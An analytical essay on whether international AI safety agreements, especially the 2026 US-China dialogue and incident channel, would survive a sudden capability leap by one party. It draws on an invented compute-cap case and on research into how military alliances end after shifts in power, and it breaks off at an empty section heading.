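# Will international AI safety agreements survive a sudden capability leap by one party?

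## The agreements, the leap and what would count as survival

An international AI safety agreement is a commitment between states about how they will develop, test or use artificial intelligence, meant to reduce the risk of serious harm. Governments' concerns include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. States seek agreements because these dangers cross borders and because a state that slows down alone may fall behind a rival. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of them.

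International AI safety agreements rest on the balance of capability at the time of signing, and that balance can change. A leap is a large, unexpected gain in AI capability by one party, whether or not the gain breaks the agreement. According to a familiar argument, a leap would destroy cooperation because the stronger party would have reason to want better terms and could not credibly promise to hold back. If it had cheated to get ahead, the others would find out too late. They would have nothing to offer that would keep it in the agreement, and outside states would begin to align with it. Each of these claims about how states behave could be wrong. How much a leap could destroy also depends on what states have agreed to, which so far is not much.

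### What states have agreed so far

Declarations are the least demanding type of agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to work together to understand the risks. Further summits followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), though the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. These declarations do not oblige a government to do, or stop doing, anything in particular, so a state that made a capability leap the day after signing one would not be violating it.

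A network of national AI institutes asks a little more of its members. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed it in 2024 so that their technical staff could compare ways of testing models and run some tests jointly. China is not a member. The institutes exchange methods and results, but no member has to tell the others when its AI capabilities increase.

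The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess the risks of the systems they use. But a leap would very likely happen in areas where these duties may not apply. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet in use.

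A verified limit would go further than any of this. It would cap something that matters for capability, most often compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), and include verification, a way for parties to check that others are complying. Several groups have drafted treaties with such a limit, but as of December 2026 none is known to be in force between rival states.

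The restraints that have a real effect are one-sided. The US government restricts which AI chips China can buy, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a slowdown in their own development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Whoever imposes a one-sided restraint can also lift it, so whether it survives a leap depends on policy and has little to do with the strength of agreements.

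### The track between Washington and Beijing

Officials from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but the talks stalled. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, with support from the technology ministries, and that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which came with a national security agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, and that any new dialogue remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiations or discussion of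 export controls.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower description, speaking of a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Malay Mail, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides had not formalised anything at that point.

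Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious" distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, and China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and, according to Lim and Kok, proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as part of consultations on trade. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported both this statement and a post by Trump the same day, in which he wrote of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is."

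The United States and China reached the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and each government published its own version. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side, and they are nearly identical. In both, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The versions differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House's and "in November 2026" in the Chinese State Council's. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the State Council continued to call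 it AI.

Neither text limits what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted to keep it that way. He wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported this remark and noted that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

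Eight weeks later, public statements still had not settled who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Staffing the channel is also difficult because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both systems who know how to test models often lack political authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate a frontier model. Past communication lines between the two capitals have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade,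 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall.

Chinese negotiators appear to have known what was missing. People close to the Chinese team told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and the specifics would have to wait for November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November talks would cover). The account's list is the most concrete one in public. The two countries would decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and how to deal with a party that fails to report. That last item would give the channel something close to an enforceable duty, and nothing comparable appears in the American statements.

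It is not clear whether the November exchange took place, and there is no public record of a separate session. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, summarised his speech as saying that the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel. A week later EconoTimes noted that the governments had not themselves announced a date for the exchange. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*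 (2026) (on what the dialogue should take up next) still described the next round as set for November. The governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange. If so, it left the staffing, the thresholds and the response to an alert as open as before, at least in public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

The one new result from Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese readout includes Xi's general line about human control but no military pledge. The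 understanding has a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said, in the interview that AsiaOne carried, that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding because the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He could be right. Keeping a human in the chain of command may burden a state about equally whether it is ahead or behind, so a leap gives it little new reason to stop, though a military that came to see human approval as a harmful delay would reason differently. Bessent takes a different view of limits on development, saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University sees the same obstacle on both sides. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but each has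 declared how much AI matters in its rivalry with the other, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

### How large the gap is now

Here, the leader is the party with the most capable AI, and a follower is a party behind it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from roughly four to fourteen months. Epoch measures the gap by counting the months between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. The figure dates from about the start of 2026 and covers only models that outsiders can test. Neither country's laboratories have to release their best models, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

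The gap is probably wider in chips. In the AsiaOne interview, Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "many years behind", though he was defending chip restrictions and had reason to present them as working. If he is roughly right, a leap from more compute is more likely to be American, while a leap from a better method could happen in either country.

The swing between four and fourteen months gives a rough idea of what "large" should mean. A change within that range is ordinary movement, while a leap takes the gap well beyond it or puts the follower in front.

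Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing. A seven-month lag means seven months of catch-up time only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. A follower that has been learning from the leader's published research or its models' output would slow down if the leader cut off access to both.

### Four features of a leap

The other parties have a grievance only if the leap was unlawful. If the party that leapt ahead kept all its obligations, the others have lost ground but have no remedy. A secret advance by a party in breach is a breakout, and the others can usually invoke a clause against it. The arrangements of 2026 forbid so little that almost any leap would be lawful.

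A lawful leap can stay hidden. A company that releases a much stronger model reveals the leap within days, but if it keeps the model for its own research, outsiders might notice nothing for months. No current agreement between the United States and China plainly requires disclosure in that case. Finding out later could do more damage than the leap itself, because the other party will wonder what else it has missed.

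The source of the gain matters most for any limit on compute. A common simplification treats the effective compute behind a model as a product:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

A treaty can cap physical compute, because chips and power lines are large, expensive objects that inspectors can in principle count. The cap doesn't limit the efficiency of the methods, which depends on code and on what researchers know. If efficiency doubles every year, a laboratory at its cap has twice the effective compute after one year and four times after two, with the same number of chips. If a discovery doubles the pace of improvement, those figures become four times and sixteen times.

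Finally, leaps differ in duration. A leap is brief if followers close the gap before anyone has to make a choice that is hard to reverse, such as leaving the agreement. Otherwise, it is lasting. Better methods tend to spread because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and because rivals can work out where to look once they know something is possible. A lead in data centres is much harder to copy, but rivals can usually see it coming. Either kind of lead could become lasting if the leader used it to speed up the next round of research.

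### What counts as survival

An agreement can stay in force on paper after it has stopped doing anything, and it can also give way to a better one by consent. So the test has to be stricter than whether the document still exists. An agreement survives a leap if its main obligations, or new ones that the parties accepted in their place, still restrain the parties in the way they wanted when they signed. After a leap there are six possible outcomes:

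- Compliance: all parties keep their obligations, and the obligations still serve their purpose.
- Compliance in form only: all parties keep the letter of their obligations, which no longer restrain the thing that the parties set out to restrain.
- Renegotiation: the parties replace the main obligations with new ones by mutual consent.
- Lawful withdrawal: a party leaves by the procedure that the agreement provides.
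- Open breach: a party breaks its obligations and does not hide it.
- Secret breach: a party breaks its obligations and conceals it.

Compliance and renegotiation count as survival. Breaking an agreement to end it, or withdrawing before its agreed end, counts as abrogation, even if the withdrawal follows the rules. Researchers who count treaties in force will score compliance in form only and secret breach as survival, so historical survival rates are probably somewhat overstated.

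### An invented case

Suppose two states have agreed to a fixed annual limit on the compute they use for AI. The stated purpose is to keep both states from building models that nobody knows how to control. Inspectors count chips and read electricity meters, and either state may leave on six months' notice. One state is seven months ahead when one of its laboratories finds a method that doubles the speed of its research without using more compute.

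The leap is lawful, comes from a method and is hidden at first. If research speed carries over fully into capability, the follower keeps its old pace and the method does not spread, then after a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one year's worth.

| Months since the leap | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag as measured by matching released models, in months |
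|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 12 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 21 | 28 | 14 |
| 24 | 31 | 15.5 |

The middle column also shows how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped at that point. The right-hand column follows Epoch AI's kind of measurement and assumes that the leader releases every model immediately. It does not change for seven months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the discovery. It leaves the range of recent years only after 21 months, when the real lead has quadrupled. A better way to detect a leap is to track how fast the leader's own models improve, but this also fails if the leader keeps them private.

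If the follower had made the discovery, it would have caught up after seven months and been five months ahead after a year. These figures probably overstate the shift in both cases. Research needs compute for experiments, so a compute cap would keep the speed-up below double, and methods spread between parties.

On the first day after the leap, the chips are where they should be and both parties are in compliance. In one respect, the cap even constrains the leader more than before, because each chip now yields more and the leader would like more of them. But the parties chose the cap to keep models below a certain level of capability, and within months it will no longer do that, even if both parties comply in good faith.

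What happens next depends on what the follower learns and when. The leader could disclose the method and accept a lower cap, or a duty to test every new model jointly whatever its compute. The agreement would then survive through renegotiation, but the leader would want a reason to give up part of its new advantage. A follower that learns of the method from its own spies may give six months' notice of withdrawal. It may instead announce that it will exceed the cap until it has caught up, which would put the follower, not the leader, in open breach. Or it may build an undeclared data centre. The leader also has more to gain from a breakout, because a hidden stock of chips now produces up to twice as much research as before, while inspectors are no better at finding chips.

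The same discovery would barely affect the arrangements that exist in 2026. The Bletchley declaration would stand, and the institutes would go on comparing tests. The incident channel would probably go unused, since a research discovery is not an incident in the ordinary sense. We could infer very little from their survival of the leap about a treaty that required its parties to give something up.

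Agreements also end for reasons unrelated to a leap, such as elections, wars or trade disputes. The useful measure is the hazard, which is the risk that an agreement ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. If an agreement's hazard is 5 percent in an ordinary year and 20 percent in the year after a leap, the leap has quadrupled the risk, but the agreement will probably survive that year. The claim that leaps destroy agreements may mean that the hazard rises or that most agreements end, and evidence that the hazard rises is not evidence that most agreements end. No verified limit on frontier AI has yet been through a leap, so any estimate of the hazard has to come from other kinds of agreement.

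## What military alliances show about partners after a shift in power

Researchers have probably studied the endings of military alliances more closely than those of any other type of security agreement. An alliance is a written promise between independent states to cooperate if war threatens, whether by fighting together, staying neutral or at least consulting each other. States have signed hundreds of them over two centuries, and many partners later became much stronger or weaker than they had been at signing. Researchers can use these cases to estimate how much a shift in power raises the risk that an alliance will end. But the United States and China are rivals, not allies, so some of the findings mean something different, or very little, for a limit on AI between them.

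### How 304 alliances ended

Leaders rarely sign an alliance they consider a bad bargain, so if they later want to leave, something has probably changed. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) started from this assumption and expected both gains and losses in power to make alliances more likely to end. A weakened ally is less help in a war, while one that has grown stronger can defend itself and may come to value freedom of action more than its partner's support.

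To test this, they followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, all formed from 1816 to 1989, until the end of 2001.

| Outcome | Alliances | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Abrogation | 105 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 14.3 |
| Fulfilment (the alliance ran to its agreed end) | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or replaced on the same main terms | 44 | – |

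Of the alliances, 180 (59 percent) ended early because at least one government chose to abrogate or renegotiate them. Only the 105 abrogated alliances, about a third of the total, clearly failed, since renegotiation counts as survival.

The real share of failures is probably somewhat higher, because Leeds and Savun relied first on what governments said about their own alliances. For example, Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977 and 1978. Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken, though Kenya may have complied in form only.

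The average lifespans in the table show why duration is a poor measure of an agreement's success. Alliances that ran to their agreed end had the shortest average lifespan, almost a year shorter than that of alliances that ended in abrogation. An AI agreement that expired on schedule after five years would have a better record than one that a party broke in its tenth year.

### How much a change in power raised the risk

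An alliance faces the risk of several kinds of ending every year, but only one of them can happen. Competing-risks analysis therefore estimates the risk of each kind separately. In the estimate for abrogation, an alliance that the partners renegotiated in its eighth year counts as eight years without abrogation and then leaves the sample. The estimate for renegotiation treats abrogated alliances in the same way. Medical researchers studying deaths from heart disease do the same with patients who die in car accidents. Within each estimate, the model compares alliances of the same age and shows how much more often those that had been through a given change ended that way, with the other measured factors held constant.

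Leeds and Savun measured power as a state's share of the world total, using an index with six components. They recorded a change if either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since the alliance began. For a state with 5 percent of world power at signing, that means a share above 5.5 percent or below 4.5 percent.

Each factor in the model has a coefficient *b*, and the corresponding change in the hazard is e^*b* − 1. For a change in power, *b* is 0.632, so the hazard of an early ending of either kind is 88 percent higher. Leeds and Savun report the percentages that test their hypotheses, and the others in this table follow from their coefficients by the same formula.

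| Factor | Early ending of either kind | Abrogation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power changed by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | unclear |
| A member's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | unclear |
| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30% | +62% | unclear | +67% (weak evidence) |
| A member formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| One more member is a democracy | −44% | −55% | unclear |
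| One major and one minor power | −54% | −59% | −46% |
| The agreement covers non-military issues too | −32% | −62% | unclear |
| The agreement is a ratified treaty | unclear | unclear | −60% (weak evidence) |
| The agreement has a fixed term | unclear | unclear | +168% |
| One more level of peacetime military coordination | +72% | +102% | unclear |

These figures come from a working paper, but the main ones are similar in the published version, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), which concentrates on opportunistic abrogation. According to *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009), the published paper found that the hazard of such abrogation rises by 152 percent after a change in power, 77 percent after a change in political institutions and 128 percent after a new outside alliance. The published abstract does not include a fall in outside threat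 among its examples, which fits the working paper's unclear result for that factor's effect on abrogation.

The largest number in the table, 226 percent for new outside alliances, is the least trustworthy. Leeds and Savun themselves call it "probably misleading", because some states look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one. The 88 percent result for power is less open to this objection, since a government's wish to leave an alliance does not change its state's share of world power. But major wars shift power and break alliances at the same time, and the main model has no separate variable for war, so part of the 88 percent may be the effect of general upheaval.

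A percentage change in a hazard is easier to understand as a change in the chance of survival. Across the sample's 3,878 alliance-years, the average risk of an early ending was at most about 4.6 percent a year. If an alliance faces a risk of 5 percent a year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If the hazard is 88 percent higher throughout, the chance falls to 0.60^1.88, or about 38 percent. If power shifts only after the fifth year, the chance is about 48 percent.

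How an alliance ends matters as much as whether it ends. Suppose the 5 percent annual risk is split equally between abrogation and renegotiation, at 2.5 percent each. After a change in power, the risk of abrogation rises to about 6.4 percent a year. The risk of renegotiation would rise by an estimated 30 percent, to about 3.3 percent, but that increase is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| After ten years | Power stable | Power changed from the start |
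|---|---|---|
| Still in force on the original terms | 60% | 37% |
| Renegotiated | 20% | 21% |
| Abrogated | 20% | 41% |

A shift in power on this scale lowers the chance that an agreement survives, whether on the old terms or on new ones, from 80 percent to about 59 percent. That is a large drop, but most agreements still survive.

The 88 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 200 percent. For abrogation alone, the interval for a change in power runs from 1.4 to 4.6 times the hazard. The difference between abrogation and renegotiation is also less certain than it looks in the table, because their intervals overlap widely and the difference could be due to chance.

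Treating abrogation and renegotiation as separate risks is also a problem, because a threat to leave often brings a partner to the negotiating table. Some of the 75 renegotiated alliances may have been about to break, and removing them from the sample once they were renegotiated makes abrogation look rarer than it would have been without new terms. Leeds and Savun had suspected that each ending might substitute for the other, and were surprised at how poorly their factors predicted renegotiation. They think this is because partners renegotiate for very different purposes. In 39 of the renegotiated cases, the new alliance had weaker obligations than the old, and these cases looked more like abrogation than the rest did. The number is small and they draw no conclusion from it. If a leader and a follower renegotiate an AI agreement after a leap, the new terms could well restrain the leader less,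 which would put the agreement in this group.

### How large, how sudden and how visible

A leap is large and unexpected, but the measure of power that Leeds and Savun used captures neither quality. It counts every change above 10 percent the same way, so an alliance whose member's share of power drifted 11 percent over twenty years is treated like one whose member doubled its share in two. Their conclusion held at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent, so it does not depend on the choice of 10 percent, but this does not show whether larger changes do more damage. The data therefore do not confirm that 88 percent is a minimum for a real leap, although that would be a natural assumption.

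Earlier work came closer to measuring suddenness. In 1991 James Morrow divided the life of each alliance into five-year periods and found that alliances ended more often in periods when a member's power changed a great deal. Scott Bennett used similar periods in a 1997 study but found no support for another of Morrow's results, that alliances between unequal powers last longer. Bennett also found no evidence that changes of regime mattered, or changes in the power of allies relative to their enemies. Leeds and Savun criticise both studies for ignoring how conditions had changed since the alliance began. This is a fair objection for slow change, because a partner can move far from its original position without changing much in any five-year period. For a sudden leap, Morrow's test may be more relevant. The disagreements also show how much these results depend on the way researchers divide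 up time and define power.

When a shift in power becomes visible may matter more than when it happens. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal and had to withdraw under American pressure, which exposed how far British power had already declined. *How a US Suez Moment Could Hollow the US Alliance System* (2025) argues that a similar exposure of American military weakness would change how US allies behave. It quotes a Royal Air Force officer who predicts that "every capital will re-price its risk" if that happens. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *US Military Primacy and Alliance Resilience* (2026) says that allies can hope for a new administration if the current one is unwilling to help, but have no such hope if the United States is unable to help.

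This argument about the future is plausible for AI, but no one has tested it on the alliance data, where yearly figures for power are little help in dating when governments noticed a change. In the invented case of the two states with a compute cap, the follower's measured lag did not change for seven months after the leader's discovery. The hazard would probably jump when the follower learned of the leap, and by more than if it had watched the gap widen month by month. A follower would also judge a leap differently from a hostile policy, since it can wait for a difficult government to be replaced but may expect the leader's advantage to last.

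### Which alliances held

Alliances that also covered matters such as trade, territory or the rights of minorities had a 62 percent lower hazard of abrogation, whatever happened to their members' power. Leeds and Savun argue that a government that breaks its military promise in such an alliance also puts the other benefits at risk, so it has reason to ask for new terms instead. Just under half of the alliances in the sample covered such matters.

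The AI dialogue of 2026 has a similar link to trade, since it grew out of trade consultations. But the United States and China quarrel about trade so often that this link could let a tariff dispute bring down an AI agreement that was working well. The average for military allies, who presumably quarrelled less, may not reflect that risk.

Alliances between one major and one minor power had a 59 percent lower hazard of abrogation. Leeds and Savun classified each alliance by its members' status when they formed it, so the finding does not show that a capability leap makes an agreement safer by making the parties less equal. A minor power that signs with a major one has accepted the inequality and probably receives something for it, such as protection in return for bases, while a state that signs as an equal and then falls behind has not agreed to such an exchange. The finding could apply to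 an AI agreement between the United States and a small country, but it gives little reason to expect that one between the United States and China would last, because they would sign as two major powers.

The 55 percent reduction in risk for democracies appears to be the effect of each additional democratic member, so an alliance of two democracies would face about 79 percent less risk than one of two autocracies. The explanation is that democratic leaders find it harder to change course abruptly and may lose office over a broken promise. Only 7 percent of the alliances joined two democracies, and 29 percent had one democratic member, as an agreement between the United States and China would.

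Other researchers doubt that democracy is the cause. According to Long's *A Winning Proposition?*, Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies lasted substantially longer, while Gartzke and Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies were less reliable when war came, because interest groups and shifting majorities make their policy unstable. Nieman and Gibler attribute reliability to how dangerous a state's strategic environment is. Once they account for this, democracies keep their promises about as often as other states. If they are right, the 55 percent partly reflects the safer surroundings of many democracies.

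Domestic politics may matter as much as power. Kimball and Alatassi cite a study by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel of alliances between 1919 and 2001. In non-democracies, abrogation was nearly four times as likely after a new leader came to power with support from different groups than the predecessor's, but in democracies such a change had no observable effect. For an AI agreement with China, a change of leadership in Beijing could therefore be as dangerous as a capability leap. The finding for democracies may be less reassuring for AI agreements, because it comes from formal alliances, and a new American president can drop the arrangements of 2026 much more easily.

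Surprisingly, partners were about as likely to abrogate ratified treaties as alliances formed by executive agreement or exchange of notes. Weak evidence suggests that they renegotiated ratified treaties less often, which would be a disadvantage in a field that changes as fast as AI. Fixed terms raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 percent but left the hazard of abrogation about the same, probably because a partner with a complaint could wait for the term to end and then ask for something better. Exit clauses for AI agreements could build on this, although the alliance data don't cover terms as short as AI might require.

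Each step up a three-level scale of peacetime coordination, such as joint commands, shared bases and common planning, was associated with a 102 percent higher hazard of abrogation. Leeds and Savun had expected such coordination to bind allies together, and they have no clear explanation for the result. They suggest that some ambitious alliances collapse in disputes over joint arrangements before those arrangements are fully working. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed on complete military integration and soon fell out over how to carry it out.

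A verified limit on AI would need a lot of this sort of coordination, including inspections, data exchanges and rules for access to data centres. If the alliance result carries over, the early years of verification would be risky for the agreement even without a capability leap. However, states may demand close coordination when they distrust each other, in which case the distrust would cause both the coordination and the abrogation.

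The same difficulty affects linked issues and fixed terms, because friendlier governments may choose different features for their agreements. Leeds and Savun say that their design cannot separate the effect of a clause from that of the circumstances that led states to write it. Adding a trade chapter to an AI agreement between hostile states would probably reduce the hazard of abrogation by much less than 62 percent.

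### Whether allies kept their word in war

Early studies found that allies joined a partner's war only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) examined what each treaty required and found that allies kept their promises in wartime 74.5 percent of the time. Many supposed betrayals had broken no promise. A neutrality pact, for example, does not oblige anyone to fight. The United States had limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan in the 1971 war with India.

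Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examines alliances from 1816 to 1944. Changes since signing in a state's power or in the way it made policy strongly predicted a broken commitment. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their commitments more often, and Leeds argues that they suffer less for doing so. Kimball and Alatassi add that in unequal alliances the major power was likely to renege, while minor powers tended to honour their promises to major ones. So although alliances between unequal powers have a low rate of abrogation, the weaker partner depends more on the stronger one's goodwill than the other way round. A follower in an AI agreement would be in much the same position after another party's leap.

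States honoured fewer of their alliance commitments after 1945. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured only 50 percent of their commitments, with a sharp difference between the earlier and later periods. The rate for defence pacts is lower. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) cites 41 percent for the whole period and counts 59 tests of such pacts before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. It also cites a rate of only 14 percent, which matches 6 of the 43 later tests. These figures imply a rate of about 61 percent before 1945.

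Storm does not believe that alliances became so unreliable, for good reasons. The method tests an alliance only if an interstate war breaks out, and such wars have become rarer. Only 19 percent of the defence alliances in force between 1945 and 2003 were tested, against 53 percent in the earlier period. Attackers also tend to avoid strong alliances and choose targets whose allies look doubtful, so an alliance that deters every attack never enters the data as a success. Formal models of alliances also support this view. Long explains that they imply states will sign only promises they mean to keep, and one of the modellers, Alastair Smith, attributes the observed violations to the way attackers select their targets.

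The scoring is also crude. An ally counts as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so weapons, bases and shows of force do not count. By this standard the United States kept none of its alliance commitments after 1945, although most of its alliances still exist. Storm counts five U.S. failures, two of them in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

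A newer paper, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. It confirms that reliability was lower after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but attributes the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. Two-thirds is probably the best single number available, and there is no strong reason to think promises between states have become worthless since 1945.

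For AI agreements, the data on how alliances end are a more useful guide than the wartime figures, because a limit on compute applies every day and has no single moment when a party must decide whether to fight. Of the 66 violated alliances that Kimball and Alatassi count in the period they studied, only 15 were violated in wartime. The selection problem also takes a different form, because a party planning a breakout, rather than an outside attacker, decides when to test an AI agreement. It can pick the moment when it expects the others to be least able to respond.

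Reputation may not restrain a party much. Kimball and Alatassi looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had been responsible for a violation, 17 later formed new alliances, compared with 31 of the other 42. They were challenging a study by Gibler, which had found that leaders who violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones while they remained in office. Both results can be true, because a state may form new alliances decades later under a different government, and a powerful state will find partners whatever it has done. The comparison also doesn't control for how attractive each state was as an ally. Even so, a party that led in AI and broke an agreement could reasonably expect others to deal with it again, especially if they needed access to its models.

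### From allies to rivals

Leeds and Savun excluded the two kinds of agreement that most resemble a limit on AI: alliances with more than two members, because each member can leave at a different time, and pure nonaggression pacts, in which states promise only not to attack each other. A compute cap is closer to a nonaggression pact than to a defence alliance, since each party mainly promises not to do something. Leeds and Savun reason that nonaggression pacts need no active coordination and therefore end for the same reasons that peace ends. If so, an AI limit between rivals might last only as long as their relations stayed tolerable, and the 5 percent a year in the worked example could be far too low. A verified limit falls somewhere between a nonaggression pact and a defence alliance, because it would require more work from its parties than a nonaggression pact does.

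The power index is also a poor measure of AI capability. It tracks broad national strength, which mostly changes slowly, and a laboratory could double the speed of its research without changing the index. The alliance results therefore concern changes in a state's general power. A leap in AI would have the same effect only if governments believed it would soon bring them military or economic power. Many officials in Washington and Beijing seem to believe this.

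A bigger difference is that a state can welcome an ally's growing power, which protects it better, but a rival's growing power is a threat. A leap should therefore raise the hazard for AI agreements between rivals by more than the alliance figures suggest. There is also an argument that it should raise the hazard by less. Military allies pool their strength, so a change in one ally's strength changes the value of the alliance. An AI safety agreement is valuable because it helps avoid accidents and misuse, and those dangers do not shrink, and may grow, when one party moves ahead.

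Which of these effects is stronger depends on the agreement's purpose. Limits on development directly affect the rivalry between the United States and China. When Bessent says that the United States cannot pause because China will not, he is worried about Chinese AI, and a leap by either side would make that fear worse. An agreement to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, the purpose he described in May, is much more like an alliance against a common enemy. A state that has just leapt ahead still has that enemy, and it has a more dangerous model to protect.

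Alliances were also 62 percent more likely to end early after the outside threat to an ally had fallen, though this result is not statistically significant at thresholds other than the 30 percent that Leeds and Savun chose. The equivalent for AI would be a discovery that made advanced models much easier to control. If the leader kept that discovery to itself, it would have less to fear from its own systems and less reason to accept limits on them, while the follower would face the same danger as before. Sharing the method would remove this difference, but it would also help the follower catch up.

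## Why a rising state cannot easily promise restraint

The alliance record shows that agreements break more often after a shift in power. When two governments abandon a bargain that both prefer to a fight, political scientists usually explain it as a commitment problem. One side will later gain from breaking the bargain and cannot credibly promise not to, so the other side acts first. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russian leaders might have wished to promise not to use that power to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it.

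In Fearon's account, a declining state can have reason to attack a rising rival even when neither is greedy and both know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. The declining state strikes because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later. A follower in AI could likewise fear that the leader will dictate terms on trade, territory or AI itself, even if it never expects an invasion.

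### The conditions for a breakdown

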